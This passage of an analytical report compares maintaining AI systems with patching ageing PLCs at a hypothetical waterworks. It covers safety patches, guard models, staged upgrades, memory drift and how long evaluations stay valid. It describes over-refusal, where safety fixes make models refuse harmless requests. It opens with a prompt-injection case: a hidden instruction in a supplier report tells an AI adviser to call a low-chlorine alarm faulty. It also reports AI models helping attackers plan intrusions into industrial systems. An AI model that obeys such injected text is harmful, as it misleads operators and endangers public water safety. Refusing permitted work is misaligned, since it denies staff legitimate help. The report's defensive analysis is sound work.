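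Suppose a supplier's maintenance report contains a hidden instruction for any AI that reads it to describe the low-chlorine alarm as faulty. The report comes from an approved sender, in the usual format, through the permitted channel, so the firewall lets it through. It should, because the adviser is there to read such reports. Blocking all supplier reports would stop the attack, but it would also remove much of the waterworks' reason for having an adviser.

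A language model may accept instructions from any text it reads, much as Peterson's insecure PLC accepts commands from anyone on its network. Patching that PLC is pointless because it still obeys every well-formed command. A model, however, follows an injected instruction only some of the time, and a good guard reduces that further. Uber's best version blocked more than 99 percent of the attacks in its benchmark. Keeping the filter up to date is therefore more useful than Peterson's rule would suggest.

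Limits on what the model can do still help after an injection succeeds. A model that can only give advice might wrongly report that an alarm is faulty, but it can't silence the alarm. The plant then depends on the operator to check the alarm, and on any independent cut-off if the operator doesn't.

### When the system needs wide access to be useful

The adviser is an easy case because it is useful with very little access. But an AI agent that plans maintenance might need to read fault records, order parts, book contractors and schedule downtime. If the waterworks removes those permissions, the agent will be safe but unable to plan maintenance.

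Some old industrial systems can't even be isolated from the rest of the network without serious operational problems, John Strand, who owns the security company Black Hills Information Security, said in comments published by The IT Nerd. He called the coalition's recommendations great advice that the industry needed 15 or 20 years ago. In his view, segmenting a plant's network is much harder than recommending it when an interruption could affect power or water.

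Barriers that get in the way of useful work also tend to weaken over time. Lee says that staff and contractors install temporary connections to move data or fix a problem, then leave them in place. Even devices that physically restrict data to one direction can end up being bypassed. Tens of thousands of PLC owners didn't keep their devices off the internet, although they were supposed to. The limits on an AI system's permissions could easily weaken in the same way. A manager might give the adviser write access for a two-week trial, and if the trial goes well, nobody removes it.

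People who forget to update a filter may also forget to remove a permission, which weakens the case for containment as an answer to neglect. However, a filter that nobody updates gradually becomes less suited to the attacks it faces, whereas if the adviser has no connection to the PLC, that protection lasts until someone adds one. Where it can, the waterworks should therefore leave out the cable rather than rely on a firewall rule, and use a firewall rule rather than a sentence in the standing instructions.

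### When the output itself does the harm

A barrier around a system does little to prevent harm that comes from the system's normal output. The waterworks' cut-off for high chlorine will stop a dangerous overdose, but it won't react if the adviser's outdated calculations lead operators to use slightly too little chlorine every day. To detect that, the plant would also need a low limit and perhaps regular laboratory tests.

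Hospitals can rely less on this kind of protection. Suppose a scanner's model marks possible tumours, and it becomes less accurate because the hospital now treats older patients than those in the model's training data. Disconnecting the scanner from every network and removing all its permissions except showing marks on a screen would not make the marks more accurate. A radiologist may catch some of the errors, but the hospital bought the model partly to catch what radiologists miss. The hospital can instead turn the model off or get a version that works for its current patients.

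## Whether a safety fix to an AI model can be made and tested on its own

The hospital would have a better choice if someone could correct the scanner's errors with older patients and leave everything else the model does unchanged. Makers of PLCs try to do this with firmware. Suppose the waterworks' 2008 PLC crashes when it receives a network message longer than the firmware expects. The manufacturer's programmer finds the instruction that copies the message into memory and adds a check on its length. The manufacturer can then list the lines that changed, resend the long message to check that the PLC rejects it, and compare the old and new versions on ordinary messages, which both should handle identically.

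When a language model explains how to silence a chlorine alarm, the explanation comes from billions of weights that also produce its answers about pumps and invoices. No single line of code produces it. If developers can still fix one behaviour separately and check the result, an AI system can get frequent small updates. If they can't, owners will have reason to retest the whole system after every fix, and they will put fixes off, as they do with PLCs.

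### What would count as a patch

A patch for an AI system can workably be defined as a recorded change that removes a specific unwanted behaviour and leaves other behaviour as it was, with a way to check both. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity*, which came out of a July 2022 workshop of security specialists, AI developers and lawyers, explains why this is hard. Flaws arise from a complex interaction between a model's training data and the training algorithm, so developers often can't predict them before training ends. Users can enter far more inputs than anyone can test. Retraining may be expensive or impossible, may make the model worse at ordinary tasks, and rarely comes with a guarantee that it hasn't introduced new flaws. A fix may also fail on copies that customers have trained further.

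People may not agree that there is a flaw. If a facial recognition system no longer recognises someone who has put on sunglasses, that person may be attacking the system or may just be wearing them because it is sunny.

The workshop report adds in a note that attempts to define an AI patch formally have run into difficulty, and that some definitions did not guarantee the removal of the flaw. It cites Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*. Machine unlearning means removing the influence of particular training data from a model, usually without retraining it from scratch. Under the common definition, unlearning has worked if the new model is close to one that retraining without the data would have produced. But different datasets can produce the same model, so a company's existing model may be one that it could have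 trained without the data. The company could then meet the definition without changing anything. Thudi and colleagues concluded that an auditor can check only whether the company used a particular unlearning algorithm.

Their result covers only fixes that delete training data, which many safety fixes don't do. Deleting data also may not fix the behaviour. For example, the waterworks' adviser might have learned a dangerous dosing rule from a bad manual. If three other manuals contain the same rule, a model retrained without the first one would still recommend it.

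Later researchers have looked for definitions of unlearning that people can check. *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) accepts that auditors generally can't verify closeness to a retrained model, and proposes a statistical test of the model's outputs instead. But outputs can mislead. Pan and Wang, in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction* (2026), found that knowledge a model seemed to have forgotten when asked single questions often came back in a longer conversation. Stronger unlearning looked more robust, but often made the model's behaviour rigid without erasing the knowledge. The survey *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) still lists guarantees of forgetting as an open problem. Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues, in *Provably Safe Model Updates* (2025), can prove that certain weight changes preserve a model's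 earlier performance, but so far only for small networks and single layers added to larger models.

### A learned prefix as a patch

*Patching LLMs Like Software* (Arif, Murugesan and colleagues, 2025) describes something closer to a firmware patch, a small file that a vendor could send to customers between major versions of a model.

A language model converts each piece of text it receives into an embedding, a long list of numbers. The patch is 50 extra embeddings that go in front of whatever the user types. They have the same form as the embeddings of real words but correspond to no words, and training sets their values. For Llama-2-7B, an open-weight model from 2023, the patch contains about 200,000 numbers, or 0.003 percent of the model's size. Adding the patch doesn't change the model's weights. The model processes the patch before every question, much as it processes standing instructions,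 so the patch can influence every answer.

To train the prefix, the vendor needs a second model that already behaves more safely. In the first stage, this reference model answers a set of prompts, and training adjusts the prefix until the old model assigns those answers a high probability. This stage keeps the text fluent but does little to make the old model safer. Afterwards, the old model favoured a safe answer over an unsafe one about half the time, which is no better than chance.

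The second stage uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, a safe one from the reference model and an unsafe one from the old model. Training adjusts the prefix to reduce this quantity:

$$L = -\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{p_{\text{patched}}(\text{safe})}{p_{\text{old}}(\text{safe})} - \log\frac{p_{\text{patched}}(\text{unsafe})}{p_{\text{old}}(\text{unsafe})}\right]\right)$$

Each *p* is the probability a model gives one of the answers. The first fraction grows when the patch makes the safe answer more likely than before, and the second shrinks when the patch makes the unsafe answer less likely. Both changes reduce *L*. The function σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. β controls the strength of the preference, and Arif and colleagues normally set it to 0.1. The second stage alone reduced toxic language but badly damaged fluency, so they kept both stages.

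For Llama-2-7B, the patch took 1,079 examples and about 1.7 GPU-hours to make, while the safer reference model took 24,576 pairs of examples and about 96 GPU-hours. The patch file is 4.71 megabytes, and the whole model is 13 gigabytes. The vendor needs only text from the reference model, which can belong to a different model family, but needs the old model's weights to calculate how to adjust the prefix. The customer needs software that accepts raw embeddings as well as text. A contractor could bring the patch to the waterworks on a USB stick if the adviser is an open-weight model. If the waterworks rents its adviser and can send it only text, the provider would have to install the patch.

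Arif and colleagues tested separate patches for toxic language, gender bias and harmful requests. They also tried a plain written instruction, such as "Generate safe responses."

| Test | Model | Unpatched | Written instruction | Patched | Reference model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts with at least one toxic answer in 25 | Llama-2-7B | 99.2% | 83.1% | 12.5% | 46.7% |
| | Llama-3-8B | 98.3% | 89.1% | 45.8% | 35.8% |
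| | Aya-23-8B | 96.7% | 90.3% | 12.5% | 16.7% |
| Sentences with a gendered word | Llama-2-7B | 29% | 28% | 1% | 0% |
| | Vicuna-7B | 31% | 30% | 0% | 0% |
| | Vicuna-13B | 33% | 32% | 0% | 0% |
| Harmful requests with an unsafe answer | Gemma2-9B | 68.0% | 40.3% | 0% | 0% |
| | Mistral-7B | 70.0% | 57.4% | 0% | 0% |
| | Llama-3-8B | 68.0% | 28.1% | 0% | 0% |

The patch did far better than the written instruction in every row, and on two models it reduced toxic answers below the reference model's level. These models are small and old, and newer ones may follow written instructions better.

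The bias results look less complete on a second measure, the model's underlying preference between male and female words. On Vicuna-13B, the patch removed every gendered word, but this preference score fell only from 0.45 to 0.43. The patched text could also become generic. In one published pair of examples, the patched Vicuna-7B continued sentences about a friend who likes grey and a friend who likes collecting by describing both as "very social and outgoing", then went on in nearly the same words.

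Arif and colleagues measured fluency by perplexity, which is how poorly another language model predicts a text. Lower is usually better. The toxicity patch raised perplexity from 8.7 to 10.9 on Llama-2-7B and from 8.0 to 14.4 on Llama-3-8B. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the two Llama models lost less than one point, but Aya-23-8B dropped from 49.4 to 44.0 percent. Its score on the computer security questions fell from 66 to 52 percent.

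The perfect scores on harmful requests warrant more caution. Perplexity rose from a little over 2 to about 9 on all three models, each time matching the reference model's perplexity to four decimal places. This suggests the patched models were giving almost exactly the reference models' refusals, which would be fine for harmful requests. But Arif and colleagues did not report how often the patched models refused harmless requests, and they ran the knowledge test only on the toxicity patches. A patch that made a model refuse everything would also have scored zero. The tests therefore show that the patch removed the unwanted behaviour on 320 requests, but not that it left the model's other behaviour unchanged.

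#### When a model needs a second patch

A model in service for years would need more than one fix. In separate tests on Llama-2-7B, a toxicity patch reduced the share of prompts with toxic answers from 100 to 43 percent. Training the same patch further to reduce gender bias raised the share to 58 percent, even with examples from the toxicity training mixed back in. A third round of training, on harmful requests, raised it to 85 percent. Keeping earlier patches fixed and adding a new one each time resulted in a higher share, 93 percent. Averaging three separately trained patches left toxicity at 99 percent and produced safe answers to only 8 percent of harmful requests, compared with 10 percent for the model with no patch.

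The paper concludes that vendors can combine patches for several risks by joining them, but its results give little support for this. Cumulative updates, like those of the most careful supplier in Schraven's study, work because a length check in one part of the firmware doesn't normally undo a password fix in another. But the prefix patches all act on the same answers, so a later one can undo an earlier one.

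### Refusing harmless requests

A safety fix can fail by being too broad. An operator who asks how to kill the pump wants to switch it off, but an AI adviser that reacts to the word "kill" may refuse to help. *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions* (2026) reports that further training on safety examples can block over 95 percent of unsafe prompts on some benchmarks, but also makes models refuse harmless ones. According to *Refuse without Refusal* (2026), these examples typically contain a refusal followed by an explanation, and the refusal wording contributes significantly to false refusals.

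A safety fix can have such side effects even if it leaves the model's weights unchanged. *Enmo Safety* (Khan, Kumar K. S. and colleagues, 2026), a draft from Intel, describes a protective layer put around models that the team could not retrain. The layer contained standing instructions, keyword rules, markers around untrusted documents and an output filter. An AI model examined the failures and proposed one small change at a time. The team's software accepted a change only if, on a separate test set, it reduced either harmful answers or refusals of harmless requests without increasing the other. This test and fixed limits on what a change could contain blocked nine of the eleven distinct proposals. Two of the nine would have increased harmful answers.

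The team developed this first version of the layer on Claude Haiku 4.5 and then tried it on GPT-5.3-Codex.

| Share of test items | Claude Haiku 4.5, without layer | With layer | GPT-5.3-Codex, without layer | With layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed instructions hidden in a document | 8.0% | 0.0% | 24.0% | 16.0% |
| Complied with a harmful request | 0.0% | 2.7% | 1.3% | 10.7% |
| Refused a harmless request | 25.2% | 23.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

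With only 150 test items, none of these differences is statistically significant, so some may be due to chance. Khan and colleagues still offer a plausible explanation for the rise in harmful answers. Both changes that the software accepted told the model not to refuse in certain situations. GPT-5.3-Codex hadn't been refusing harmless requests, so the new text only made it more permissive. A sentence that corrects a fault in one model may therefore create a fault in another.

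The team later revised the layer and tested it on six models. The revised layer significantly reduced the number of unsafe answers from the two weakest models and had no significant effect on the other four. Removing or rewording the permissive sentences had no measurable effect on the number of unsafe answers, but it raised refusals of harmless tasks involving tools by 4 to 28 percentage points in all four models tested.

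The researchers also found mistakes in their own tests. The AI model that judged the answers often counted a summary that mentioned a hidden instruction as obeying it. A simpler program for spotting refusals agreed with this judge barely more often than chance would predict. After correcting the judging, the researchers could no longer compare new results with old ones. Someone testing a language model therefore also has to test the judge, whereas an engineer testing a PLC can see whether the pump started.

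### Testing upgrades in stages

If developers can't isolate a fix, they can still test the complete system before relying on each new version. Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Governed Capability Evolution* with an AI agent that controlled a simulated robot arm and had separate modules for grasping, aligning and placing objects. One version of the arm never received upgrades, another installed every new module immediately, and a third checked each module before installing it.

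The checks tested whether the robot's existing software could still use the new module, whether the existing safety limits still covered it, whether it behaved much like the old one, and whether the robot could still recover from a failure. The module then ran in an isolated test and in shadow mode, without controlling the arm. Once a module was active, the system kept monitoring it and could restore the old version.

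The paper illustrates the need for the last two checks with a grasping module that succeeds more often because it grips 40 percent harder and skips an alignment step. Each grip stays below the force limit, so the module passes every grip under a rule that checks one action at a time. But irregular events rise from 5 to 18 percent, and the robot's recovery procedure relied on the skipped alignment step.

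These are the results in the last of six rounds of upgrades, averaged over 15 runs:

| | No upgrades | Unchecked upgrades | Checked upgrades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 65.5% | 72.9% | 67.4% |
| Unsafe activations | 0% | 60.0% | 0% |
| Policy violations | 10.2% | 28.2% | 9.4% |

The 60 percent appears to mean that nine of the 15 runs had an unsafe activation in that round. Checking prevented this. On average, unchecked upgrades improved task success by 7.4 percentage points and checked upgrades by 1.9, about a quarter as much. This fits poorly with the paper's hypothesis that checking would also preserve most of the benefit of upgrading. However, the difference was not statistically significant, so it is uncertain how much checking reduces the benefit.

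The arm that never changed did nearly as well as the arm with checked upgrades and was just as safe. A plant manager could reasonably cite this result as a reason to leave a working system alone, although nothing in the comparison made the old version riskier over time, as new attacks or changed conditions might in a real plant.

In a separate screening test, the initial checks accepted all 18 good modules and rejected 18 of 24 faulty ones. Later stages found problems that the initial checks had missed. Shadow mode found 40 percent of the regressions detected before activation, and it was the only stage that revealed modules that kept retrying a failed movement. To test recovery, the team added sensor noise, delays and changed conditions after activating an upgrade. Rollback to the old version succeeded in about 80 percent of attempts. Rollback was not available in the arm with unchecked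 upgrades and did not apply to the arm without upgrades.

A simulation is useful because the team planted the faults and so knew exactly how many the checks had missed, which nobody knows in a real plant. But the team designed the faults to break the same four things the checks tested, and the checks might miss unanticipated faults more often. The simulator could also restore an earlier state instantly, whereas a real arm may be holding something when the new module fails. At the waterworks, reloading an old dosing model would not remove the chlorine that the new one had already added. The study is good evidence that different stages catch different faults, but its detection and recovery rates may not hold for real equipment.

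### How fully a change can be tested

Industrial patches can also cause regressions, and conventional tests can miss faults, as CrowdStrike's did in 2024. But testers can check more of an industrial patch's possible effects than they can for a change to an AI model. The manufacturer of a programmable logic controller (PLC) knows which lines of firmware changed and can often work out which functions they can't affect. The PLC reads a fixed set of sensors, each with a known range, and should respond to the same readings in the same way from one day to the next. Adding a new prefix to an AI model's input or retraining the model might alter any answer to any text, and the same question can produce different answers on different days, so testers can only check a sample.

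The size of the sample limits what testers can conclude. If *n* independent tests produce no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. For the 320 harmful requests in the patching study, that upper limit is just under 1 percent. To show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, testers would need about 30,000 answers without a failure, and a reliable way to judge them all. Even then, the result would apply only to requests like those in the sample, and an attacker will look for different ones.

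Some AI fixes are easier to test. If the waterworks removes the adviser's access to the PLC, an engineer can confirm that an attempt to connect fails. If it changes the threshold of a model that monitors chlorine readings, the engineer can replay five years of readings and list every alarm that would appear or disappear. A guard model is harder to test because its input can be any text. But a guard that only allows or blocks messages can't introduce a mistake into the adviser's answer about pump maintenance, so testers need to look for only two errors, blocking a good answer and allowing a bad one.

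The argument that AI settings avoid the PLC's problem is therefore strongest for permissions and numerical thresholds, fairly strong for guards, and weaker for standing instructions. An engineer can test a dose limit in the PLC's control program by requesting one dose just below it and one just above. After changing the dose limit in the adviser's instructions, someone would need to ask it hundreds of questions to learn how reliably it follows the limit and whether it now refuses to discuss doses at all.

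## How risk grows while a system stays the same

Suppose the waterworks asks its adviser those hundreds of questions, the adviser passes, and nobody updates it for eight years. It may then be less safe than on the day it passed. Attackers may have learned more about it, its surroundings may have changed, or the notes it keeps may have changed while its weights stayed the same.

### Attackers learn more

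Over the years, more people learn about the 2008 PLC's flaws, and the flaws take less effort to use. The effort usually drops most when someone publishes an exploit, which is working attack code that others can copy. Sivesind (2026), in *OT/ICS Report*, cites Dragos' annual review, which put the median time from the disclosure of a flaw to a public exploit at 24 days in 2025.

Sivesind doesn't say whether the 24-day median includes flaws that never got an exploit. It probably doesn't, because otherwise at least half of all disclosed flaws would have had a public exploit within 24 days. Dragos found that attackers were actively exploiting only 4 percent of the year's flaws. The median is therefore best read as the typical delay for flaws that do get an exploit, and many may never get one.

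Some attackers exploit the time owners need to install patches. Dragos tracks one such group, which it calls AZURITE, that quickly adopts published exploit code. Attacks can also start before a flaw is disclosed. In several incidents, Dragos told the manufacturer about a flaw that attackers were already using, then waited more than 90 days for it to become public while attacks continued elsewhere. Even owners who read every advisory on the day it came out would have learned of these flaws months after attacks began.

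Advisories can also mislead owners about which flaws to fix first. A plant that can install only a few patches during an outage will probably start with patches for the flaws with the highest severity scores, but Dragos judged a quarter of the scores in the main US databases to be wrong.

#### The cost of attacking an unusual device

According to Dodson and colleagues, the variety of old controllers helped protect them by making each new attack expensive to develop. If AI makes it cheap to adapt an attack, an unchanged controller loses some of that protection.

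In 2026, researchers at the security company Forescout used AI to adapt a working exploit for one model of WAGO controller to another. They succeeded, but an expert had to guide the AI and correct its mistakes. The last stage took more than eight hours and cost about $536 in AI model fees. When they tried to extend the attack, they permanently disabled the controller. Forescout concedes that the same expert might have done the original job faster and more cheaply without AI.

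Forescout ran the test with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, while its own examples of frontier models are Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber. The headline of Jones (2026), *Frontier AI helps exploit flaws in tests using key industrial devices*, therefore makes the result sound more advanced than it was, and the test may understate what the strongest models of the time could do. It covers only one exploit and one target, so it can't show how often such attempts succeed, but it does show that an attacker can now get some help with the work that used to make unusual controllers unattractive targets.

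Planning an attack seems to be easier for AI than building one. *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems* (Sabin, 2026) describes tests in which the security company Frenos gave ten models information about industrial targets and asked them to work out the steps to a given objective. Three models produced a successful plan in roughly 90 percent of attempts. Three others that Frenos considered frontier models succeeded in 17.9 to 31.9 percent. The best open-weight model from outside the US succeeded in 36.2 percent, and the best American open-weight model in 5.2 percent. The spread is hard to interpret because Frenos didn't name the models, and a successful plan still has to be turned into a working attack.

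In the Booz Allen laboratory test, AI models went further and moved physical equipment. They met every objective in all eight scenarios, according to Townsend. This result is weak evidence about success rates elsewhere, because a laboratory may be easier to attack than a real plant, or harder if the plant has poor defences.

#### More attempts with the same methods

Outside the laboratory, the main change so far is in the number of attacks. CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), an alert dated 30 November, covers software that uses AI agents to automate parts of an intrusion. By November the agency had responded to numerous incidents involving these tools at federal agencies, state and local governments, and critical infrastructure organisations. According to the alert, the tools let attackers work faster, reach more organisations and try more routes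 into each one, but don't change attackers' tactics or the flaws they target. The alert is about networks generally and doesn't say how many of the incidents involved industrial controllers.

Patrick Miller's post for Ampyx Cyber describes a campaign, reported by Microsoft, in which a group used an AI tool to attempt sign-ins to Microsoft 365 accounts at more than 2,250 organisations, making 2,900 attempts a minute. Miller also cites the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which thinks such tools give typical attackers no new abilities. It found attackers exploiting weaknesses left by years of neglect, such as default passwords and exposed credentials.

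A flaw that was tolerable in old equipment for a decade can become a serious problem without anyone discovering anything new, if automation brings more attackers. As a hypothetical example, suppose ten attackers a year used to come across the waterworks' network, and each had a 1 percent chance of trying to get into the PLC and succeeding. The chance of at least one break-in that year would be about 10 percent. If automation raises the number of attackers to a hundred, with the same skills and the same 1 percent chance each, the yearly risk rises to about 63 percent.

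#### Attacks on an unchanged guard

An AI system's guard model can fall behind in a similar way. Uber's best guard blocked 99.2 percent of the attacks in its benchmark. If nobody changed the guard or its lists, it would presumably still block about the same share of those attacks in 2034. But attackers keep only the wordings that work, so the attacks a guard faces become less and less like the ones in its test. If the guard is an open-weight model, attackers can also practise on their own copy, where nobody sees the failed attempts.

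A benchmark score is therefore most reassuring to the waterworks when it is new. Rerunning the old test every year would confirm that the guard still works as it did, but the test would need recent attacks to show whether the guard still protects the adviser.

### The surroundings change

Drift can start with a worn sensor. Suppose the model in the waterworks' new PLC raises an alarm when the chlorine reading falls below 0.5 milligrams per litre, and wear makes the sensor read another 0.02 milligrams per litre too high each year. If nobody recalibrates it, after eight years it reads 0.16 too high, and the alarm doesn't sound until the true level is below 0.34. The threshold and the model's weights haven't changed, so an engineer who compared the software with the approved version would find no difference.

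In that example the readings no longer mean what they used to, but drift can also occur when the readings are accurate and the right response to them has changed. If the waterworks starts taking water from a river instead of a borehole, a chlorine level that was adequate before may be too low, because river water contains more organic matter. A model trained on ten years of borehole data would classify the reading as normal and raise no alarm.

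The people who use a system are part of its surroundings too. Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *The AI Evaluability Gap*, give the example of insurance underwriters who rely on a recommendation engine for ten years and stop maintaining the independent judgement that the engine was originally evaluated against. At the waterworks, the operators who took part in the adviser's approval test may have dosed chlorine by hand for years and caught eight out of ten bad recommendations. If their successors have always had the adviser and catch only four out of ten, the number of bad recommendations that reach the pump triples, from two in ten to six, even though the adviser makes the same number of mistakes as before.

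Srivastava and Sah argue that evidence about AI goes out of date unusually quickly, partly because users change their behaviour in response to the system and partly because an agent's actions can alter the conditions it later faces. That seems right for an agent that orders parts and schedules work, but less so for a model that monitors one chlorine sensor in a plant that hardly changes. Such a model might stay accurate for many years.

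Change can also make a system safer. If the waterworks installs an independent cut-off for high chlorine, the old adviser's errors become less dangerous.

The harmful changes are harder to notice than a software flaw, though. When someone finds a flaw in a common PLC, the manufacturer or a government agency usually publishes an advisory that every owner can read. No one does this when a town's river changes, so the waterworks has to find out from its own records.

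Srivastava and Sah show why such records matter with two imaginary hospitals that use the same diagnostic model and both report 94 percent accuracy. One introduced the model through a randomised trial, logs every case where a doctor overrules it, and monitors it for drift. The other has only the accuracy figure. If both hospitals began to treat older patients and the model became less accurate, doctors at the first would probably overrule it more often, and the log would show it. The second hospital has no log, so it could keep reporting 94 percent for years.

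### The system's own notes change

Some AI agents keep information between conversations, for example by saving summaries of what users tell them and looking them up later. The weights stay fixed, but the agent's answers also depend on the saved text, which changes with every conversation. PLC firmware offers little precedent for this, because the firmware doesn't rewrite itself while the controller is running.

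In *Your Agents Are Aging Too*, Zhu, Ro and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark called AgingBench to measure the effect. They tested ten memory systems and six models in six settings, such as a research assistant and a company knowledge base, with more than 400 runs of 50 to 200 sessions each. Each session is a generated conversation of roughly 1,700 to 2,000 words with facts planted in it. In the main experiments, the agent answered questions about those facts at ten checkpoints between session 8 and session 50, and a program compared its answers with the correct ones.

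The benchmark distinguishes four kinds of degradation:

- Compression: the agent shortens its notes and drops a detail, such as the minimum speed of a pump.
- Interference: the right fact is still stored, but similar ones crowd it out, so the agent might give the dose limit for a different tank.
- Revision: a value changes and the agent keeps using the old one.
- Maintenance: an operation on the agent, such as replacing the model that writes its notes, causes it to lose facts it had kept.

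These are the results for six of the memory systems with GPT-6 Luna as the model. The last column compares runs in which the team replaced the memory-maintaining model at session 30 to runs in which it didn't.

| Memory system | Facts lost from memory | Drop in accuracy on facts still stored | Changed facts answered with an old value | Extra facts lost after replacing the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
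| Naive RAG (searches the raw conversations) | 0% | 37 points | 54% | 0 points |
| MemoryOS | 0% | 22 points | 85% | 0 points |
| SimpleMem | 0% | 11 points | 9% | 0 points |
| Self-managed notes | 9% | 3 points | 6% | 18 points |
| Summarize | 56% | 21 points | 13% | 24 points |
| Consolidating | 97% | 17 points | 4% | −1 point |

Systems that keep everything lose no facts, but they often retrieve a wrong or outdated one. Systems that repeatedly rewrite a short summary tend to track the latest value better, but they lose details that never changed. The Consolidating system had lost 97 percent of the planted facts by session 50. At the waterworks, it would probably have this month's dose limit but no longer have a record of which valve sticks.

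Zhu and colleagues emphasise that no memory system was best on all four measures. With a different model, Claude Haiku 5.5, two of the systems, self-managed notes and SimpleMem, had losses of 6 percent or less on every measure. Degradation over 50 sessions is therefore not inevitable, and it depends heavily on which memory system and model the owner chooses.

A stronger model doesn't help with everything. It can't use a fact that the search never retrieves, so Naive RAG did about as badly on interference with GPT-6 Luna as with the much older GPT-4o mini. Questions that depend on the whole history were difficult even when the agent was given all the past conversations. An example would be an operator asking how many times the dose limit had changed since spring.

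Replacing an outdated model can also cause losses. In the Consolidating system, replacing Claude Haiku 4.5, apparently with the newer Haiku 5.5, led to the loss of an additional 64 percentage points of stored facts. The new model was better at many things but worse at preserving those facts. A waterworks that updates its adviser after several years of use faces this risk, although it comes from changing the system rather than from ageing in an unchanged one.

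Users may not notice when the memory fails. With GPT-4o mini and Naive RAG, the agent rarely replied that it didn't know and increasingly gave a value that belonged to someone else. Zhu and colleagues note that their instructions discouraged such replies by asking for a bare value. But they also tried requests that relied on a stored fact without stating it, such as drafting an email to "my gym". The agent was less accurate on these than on direct questions, and it asked the user for the missing information in only a minority of the failures.

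The benchmark measures recall and doesn't test whether an agent becomes more willing to answer dangerous requests. Poor recall could still be a safety problem if the agent forgets a dose limit or a warning about a faulty sensor. A limit written into the standing instructions would be better protected than one an operator mentioned in conversation, because the agent doesn't rewrite those instructions.

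Sessions also don't convert to a fixed number of years, because systems are used at different rates. With three conversations a day, one per shift, the waterworks' adviser would reach 50 sessions in 17 days and 200 in just over two months. With one conversation a week, 200 sessions would take nearly four years. The benchmark leaves out worn sensors, new staff and attackers, so it measures only how quickly notes can deteriorate with use.

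Unlike most other kinds of ageing, this one is partly reversible. The waterworks could delete the notes and return the adviser to the state the evaluators tested. But the waterworks would lose any useful information in the notes, and someone would first have to realise that the notes had become unreliable.

### How long an evaluation stays convincing

The owner of an ageing system usually doesn't know whether it has become less safe, or by how much, only that the evaluation is getting older. Srivastava and Sah treat this uncertainty as a separate problem. In their framework, an organisation should make a decision, such as keeping a system in service, only if the evidence supports it with enough confidence. Confidence can fall even if the system works as well as ever, because nobody has checked whether the old evidence still applies.

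They illustrate the decline with an exponential formula:

$$\text{Conf}(t) \approx \text{Conf}_0 \, e^{-\lambda (t - t_0)}$$

Conf₀ is the confidence at the time of the evaluation, *t* − *t*₀ is the time since then, and λ is the rate of decay, which depends on the system and its surroundings. If τ is the lowest acceptable confidence, the evaluation expires once ln(Conf₀/τ)/λ has passed. Suppose the waterworks starts with a confidence of 0.95 and requires at least 0.80. With a λ of 0.1 per year, which might suit the model watching the chlorine sensor, the evaluation lasts about 21 months. With a λ of 1 per year, which might suit an agent with many tools, it lasts about 63 days.

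Those inputs are invented, and the formula is only a heuristic. Srivastava and Sah warn in a footnote that they did not derive it, that real decay is often discontinuous, and that confidence can rise as well as fall. Confidence in the PLC would drop on the day someone published a serious flaw, not by a little every week. Confidence in the adviser might rise during a year of well-checked good answers, then collapse when a stranger posted wording that gets past its guard. In the formula, confidence also falls towards zero, but the paper states more generally that it falls to the level it would have with no evidence, which needn't be zero.

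The formula is useful for arguing that two systems approved on the same day may need another review at very different times. Calculating an expiry date from it would require measuring λ first, and there may be no single constant rate to measure.

### How long a known flaw stays open

Exposure to a published flaw is easier to calculate, because it has a beginning and an end. Suppose someone discloses a flaw in the PLC at a random time, and the manufacturer releases a fix the same day. The waterworks installs fixes only at planned outages, which come every *T* days. The wait for the next outage, *w*, is then equally likely to be anything between 0 and *T*. A public exploit appears *e* days after disclosure. If the outage comes first, the PLC is never exposed to the exploit. Otherwise it is exposed for *w* − *e* days. The average over all possible waits is

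$$\frac{1}{T}\int_e^T (w-e)\,dw = \frac{(T-e)^2}{2T}$$

when *T* is greater than *e*, and zero when it isn't. The table uses Dragos' median of 24 days for *e* and, for comparison, an exploit that appears on the day of disclosure. The intervals between updates are invented.

| Days between updates | Mean exposure, exploit after 24 days | Mean exposure, exploit on day 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 0 days | 7 days |
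| 30 | 0.6 days | 15 days |
| 90 | 24.2 days | 45 days |
| 365 | 159.3 days | 182.5 days |
| 1,095 | 523.8 days | 547.5 days |

A plant that stops every three years is exposed to each such flaw for about 524 days on average, while one that updates every fortnight isn't exposed at all. If one flaw of this kind appeared each year, the slower plant would have about 1.4 open at any time, on average.

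Faster exploits make little difference to the slow plant. If AI cut the delay from 24 days to zero, the plant's exposure would grow by less than 5 percent, because it was already exposed for most of the time between outages. For an owner who updates every 30 days, exposure would rise from less than a day to 15 days. Faster exploits would therefore hurt fairly careful owners the most. For the slow plant, the increase in attempts that CISA describes is a bigger concern, because more attackers will try the same flaw during those 524 days.

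#### When the fix is only partly effective

The calculation so far assumes that the fix works completely. That may be reasonable for a missing length check in firmware, but a filter for an AI model may stop only some versions of an attack. Suppose 10 percent of attacks still succeed after the fix, and the system stays in service for another five years (1,825 days). If each of those days counts as a tenth of a fully exposed day, the incomplete fix adds the equivalent of about 182 fully exposed days.

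Updating every fortnight then leaves about 182 days of exposure instead of none, and updating every three years leaves about 706 instead of 524. Under these assumptions, installing complete fixes once a year, with 159 days of exposure, is slightly better than installing incomplete ones every fortnight. Being able to change AI settings quickly helps much less if the changes don't fully work.

The estimate of 182 days could be wrong in either direction. It could be too high because a provider that updates every two weeks wouldn't normally stop after one attempt. If it fixed the remaining 10 percent a year later, the incomplete fix would add only about 36 days. The estimate could also be too low, because attackers who learn which 10 percent of attacks still succeed will use those and drop the rest, and the filter could soon stop far less than 90 percent of actual attempts.

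#### What the calculation leaves out

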